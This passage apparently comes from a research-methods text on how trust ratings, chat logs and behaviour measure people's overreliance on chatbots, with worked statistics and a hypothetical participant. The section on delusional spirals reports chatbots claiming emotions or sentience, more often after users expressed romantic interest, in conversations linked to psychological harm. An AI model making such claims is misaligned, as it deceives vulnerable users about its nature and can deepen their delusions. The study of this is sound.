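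Trust was related to both checking and agreement. Yazan and colleagues measured it with four statements and then estimated how behavior differed between people one standard deviation apart in trust, with the other measured factors held constant. They report the results in log-odds, which also give the factor by which the odds change:

| Behavior | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
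| Opening an ordinary web page | −2.72 | 0.07 |
| Opening another AI tool | −1.18 | 0.31 |
| Sending the quiz chatbot a message | +0.99 | 2.7 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | +0.71 | 2.0 |
| Agreeing with a correct answer | +0.54 | 1.7 |

The first result looks enormous partly because so many people either always or never checked. The model estimates that people's inclination to check varied with a standard deviation of 5.33 for reasons other than the measured factors. This allows a rough conversion to a correlation between trust and a person's underlying inclination to check:

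r ≈ −2.72 ÷ √(2.72² + 5.33²) ≈ −0.45

By this estimate, trust accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people. The relationship is substantial, but it would still be easy to find trusting people who check everything and distrustful people who check nothing.

People with more trust were also more likely to message the quiz chatbot. If they asked it whether its answer was right, they could honestly tell an interviewer that they had checked, although they had only gone back to the same source.

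Yazan and colleagues conclude that prior trust was one of the main influences on whether participants decided to verify the chatbot's answers. However, participants rated their trust after the quiz. Someone who had just found three of the chatbot's errors by searching the web might trust chatbots less, so checking may also have affected trust. Measuring trust immediately before the quiz might prompt people to check, so it would be better to measure it a week earlier.

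In another experiment, trust ratings did not reflect a clear difference in behavior. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a language model, telling about half that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. The two groups gave their partners similar trust ratings (averages of 5.56 and 5.68). But requests for a judgement or decision made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and only 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The label may not fully explain this difference, because the researchers had also instructed the models in the second group to act like a person.

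Answers to an indirect question predicted these requests better. Before the conversation, people in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI. The odds of making at least one such request were 55% higher for each additional standard deviation of warmth in the metaphor.

### Why a weak correlation can hide a stronger one

Suppose a study finds a correlation of only 0.3 between trust ratings and overreliance. Before concluding that the ratings are nearly useless, we need to know how reliable both measures are. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance. Chance errors in either measure weaken the correlation:

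observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the overreliance test has a reliability of 0.4, the researcher should expect to find

0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Even if what people said were perfectly related to what they did, measurement error would limit the correlation to 0.6 in this study. Behavior is often harder to measure reliably than questionnaire responses, because each person answers only a few questions and can easily get one right by luck. The trust statements in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93.

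The formula for alpha shows how much adding questions would help. If people's responses to different wrong answers correlate at 0.18 on average, three wrong answers give a reliability of 0.40 and twelve give 0.72. Using twelve would raise the expected correlation with trust from 0.3 to about 0.4, even with the same questionnaire and people.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing advice from a language model. With only two questions per task, an individual's overreliance rate would be close to meaningless, so the researchers pooled the answers of everyone in a group.

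Their results also show how much a measure of behavior can depend on its definition. For the jars, they tried three ways of deciding whether someone had relied on the advice:

| What counts as relying on the advice | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Moving towards it at all | 79.7% |
| Moving more than halfway | 60.7% |
| Adopting it almost completely | 32.7% |

Someone who says "I mostly went with my own estimate" could be right by the third definition and wrong by the first. A researcher should choose the definition before looking at the results and ideally ask participants a question that matches it, such as "How far did you move towards the advice?"

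As in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, people's confidence wouldn't have been enough to show whether they were right to follow or reject the advice. Bo and colleagues found that in some conditions confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

Researchers can correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by 0.6, but this also magnifies the uncertainty. With 52 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.53. After the correction, the range is about 0.05 to 0.88, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The correction also works only if errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. If the people who copy most are also the most eager to appear sceptical, it can't remove the resulting bias in their trust ratings.

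A weak measure isn't useful for judging individuals, even if the underlying relationship is strong. If the observed correlation between trust and overreliance is 0.3, about 60% of people with above-average trust will also have above-average overreliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

### What chat logs show about delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and some came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also collected the 185 written accounts. They used a language model to search the logs for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

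All 19 users had at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, but AI sentience was a main theme in only nine of the researchers' summaries of what had gone wrong. Coders found a belief in AI consciousness in 17% of the first-hand written accounts. The groups aren't directly comparable, but a short account might leave such a belief out because it isn't central to the story. A man who came to think he had invented faster-than-light travel may write about the invention, his job and his marriage, and not mention that he once told ChatGPT it was self-aware.

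The logs also show what the chatbot wrote and when. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. According to Moore and colleagues, it was 3.9 times as likely to do so within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest. Hardly anyone could remember this in detail months later, so someone might sincerely say "I came to believe that she was conscious" without remembering how often the chatbot had told them so.

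Later accounts can still be accurate. Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of the same people corroborated their logs. But an accurate account can leave out things that turn out to be important.

The finding that all 19 users did something is also less striking than it sounds. The researchers had excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. And when a log is very long, even a good classifier will probably find a false example of almost anything. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 messages is

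1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The real error rate was probably higher for some features. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one feature, the classifier reported 49 matches, and a majority of human coders agreed with only 19. The researchers also read the transcripts and quote users who wrote things like "this is a conversation between two sentient beings", so false alarms can't explain the whole result. But a claim about how many users did something at least once should rely on messages that a person has read. The researchers did this for the most serious features, confirming 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They were less careful about romantic interest, which they attribute to all 19 users in one place and to 15 in another.

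Logs also can't show whether somebody meant what they typed. One participant started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The participant's messages may have looked much the same before and after this change. An interviewer could go through the log with the participant and ask when they stopped thinking of it as a story.

### What the logs leave out

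A chat log doesn't record what people do outside the conversation. Suppose Leila reads a chatbot's answer that a museum in Copenhagen is open on Mondays and accepts it without comment. The log would look the same whether she then phoned the museum to check or copied the opening hours into an itinerary for a trip she never took. A browser record like Yazan and colleagues' would include a visit to the museum's website but not the phone call.

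People may also use several chatbots or delete the conversations they find most embarrassing. Cheng and colleagues asked for complete histories but acknowledge that participants could have left some conversations out.

The way researchers prepare chat histories can also remove signs that users doubted an answer. When a user asks ChatGPT for a new version of an answer, or edits an earlier message, the downloaded history splits into branches. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation so that they could analyse it as a single thread. This is reasonable for studying long conversations, but in a study of overreliance, the discarded branches may contain answers that users had rejected.

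People's messages don't show their motives either. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 81% of participants said they turned to AI for personal questions because it was available when they needed it, and 58% because it felt less judgemental than a person. Two people could send identical messages at midnight, one because nobody else was awake and the other because they were afraid of what their friends would think.

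### Who donates their chats?

People who share their conversations may differ from people who don't. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Only 237 of them (21%) donated chats. Their figures for companionship vary widely:

| Measure | Share |
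|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% |
| Described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% |
| Had at least one companionship conversation (donors only) | 92.9% |

The first and last figures could both be accurate, because someone who uses the site mainly for adventure stories may have had one conversation about feeling lonely. The last figure describes only people who donated chats. It also needs caution because Zhang and colleagues state that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Even if everyone who chose companionship had donated chats, the overall share among donors would be no more than about 77%.

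The direction of donor bias is hard to predict. Someone who is ashamed of asking a chatbot about their marriage every night may refuse to donate, which would make such use look rarer than it is. Someone who worries about their use may donate because they want to see the analysis, which would make it look more common. If everyone has completed the same survey, researchers can check whether donors and non-donors answered differently. Similar answers are reassuring, but they can't rule out a difference in behavior that people don't report.

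In Cheng and colleagues' study, 932 people started the first survey, 139 were eligible and 52 finished. Among these donors, 23% named their most frequent role correctly, but the true figure for everyone eligible may be quite different. It would be 9% (12/139) if none of the other 87 eligible people would have answered correctly and 71% (99/139) if all of them would have, though neither extreme is plausible.

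To protect their privacy, participants in this study sent the researchers only Gemini's labels and some usage data, not their messages. This probably made people more willing to take part, but it also means that nobody can check whether a surprising result came from a wrong label.

### When the measures disagree

A researcher who finds a conflict can work through it in this order:

1. Write down exactly what each measure covers, including the task, the period and whether it counts people, conversations or messages. Many conflicts disappear here, as Anthropic's might.
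2. Work out how large a difference chance and coding errors could produce. For an individual, this mainly depends on how many wrong answers they saw.
3. Go back to particular moments with the participant. Show them the record and ask what they did next.
4. Use each measure only for what it can show. Behavior shows whether someone accepted an error. Only the person can say what they believed or which decisions they meant to keep, though their answer may be wrong.
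5. If two explanations remain, collect new data that would distinguish them. Averaging the measures into a single score would only hide the conflict.

Suppose Ruth plans a trip with a chatbot in a think-aloud study. Beforehand, she averages 2.4 out of 7 on the trust items. The chatbot gives her 20 answers, 8 of them wrong, and she accepts 7 of the wrong ones. She voices no doubts about these and opens no other pages. Afterwards she says that she doesn't trust chatbots, but that it wasn't her holiday.

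| Measure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating of 2.4 | Ruth describes herself as distrusting chatbots | Whether she acts on her distrust |
| 7 of 8 wrong answers accepted | She overrelied on the chatbot in this task | Whether she does so when the result matters to her |
| No doubts voiced | There is no sign that she noticed the errors | Whether she had doubts that she didn't mention |
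| No other pages opened | She didn't check the answers on screen | Whether she would normally check later |
| "It wasn't my holiday" | A possible reason for her behavior | Whether it is the real reason |

Her overreliance rate is 88%, with a 95% range of about 53% to 98% by the Wilson formula. Even the low end is above half, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Her low trust rating doesn't change this result, but it may still be sincere. She may distrust chatbots in general but be unable to tell which answers are wrong, or she may think that distrust is the respectable answer. She voiced no doubts, but that doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

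Ruth overrelied on the chatbot in this task despite reporting low trust. To test her explanation that "it wasn't my holiday", the researcher could repeat the task with a trip she is really planning, let her use her phone and any website, and contact her again after she has booked. If she checks most of the important claims this time, the low stakes probably explain much of the first result. If she books a hotel based on another wrong answer, the low stakes were not the whole explanation.
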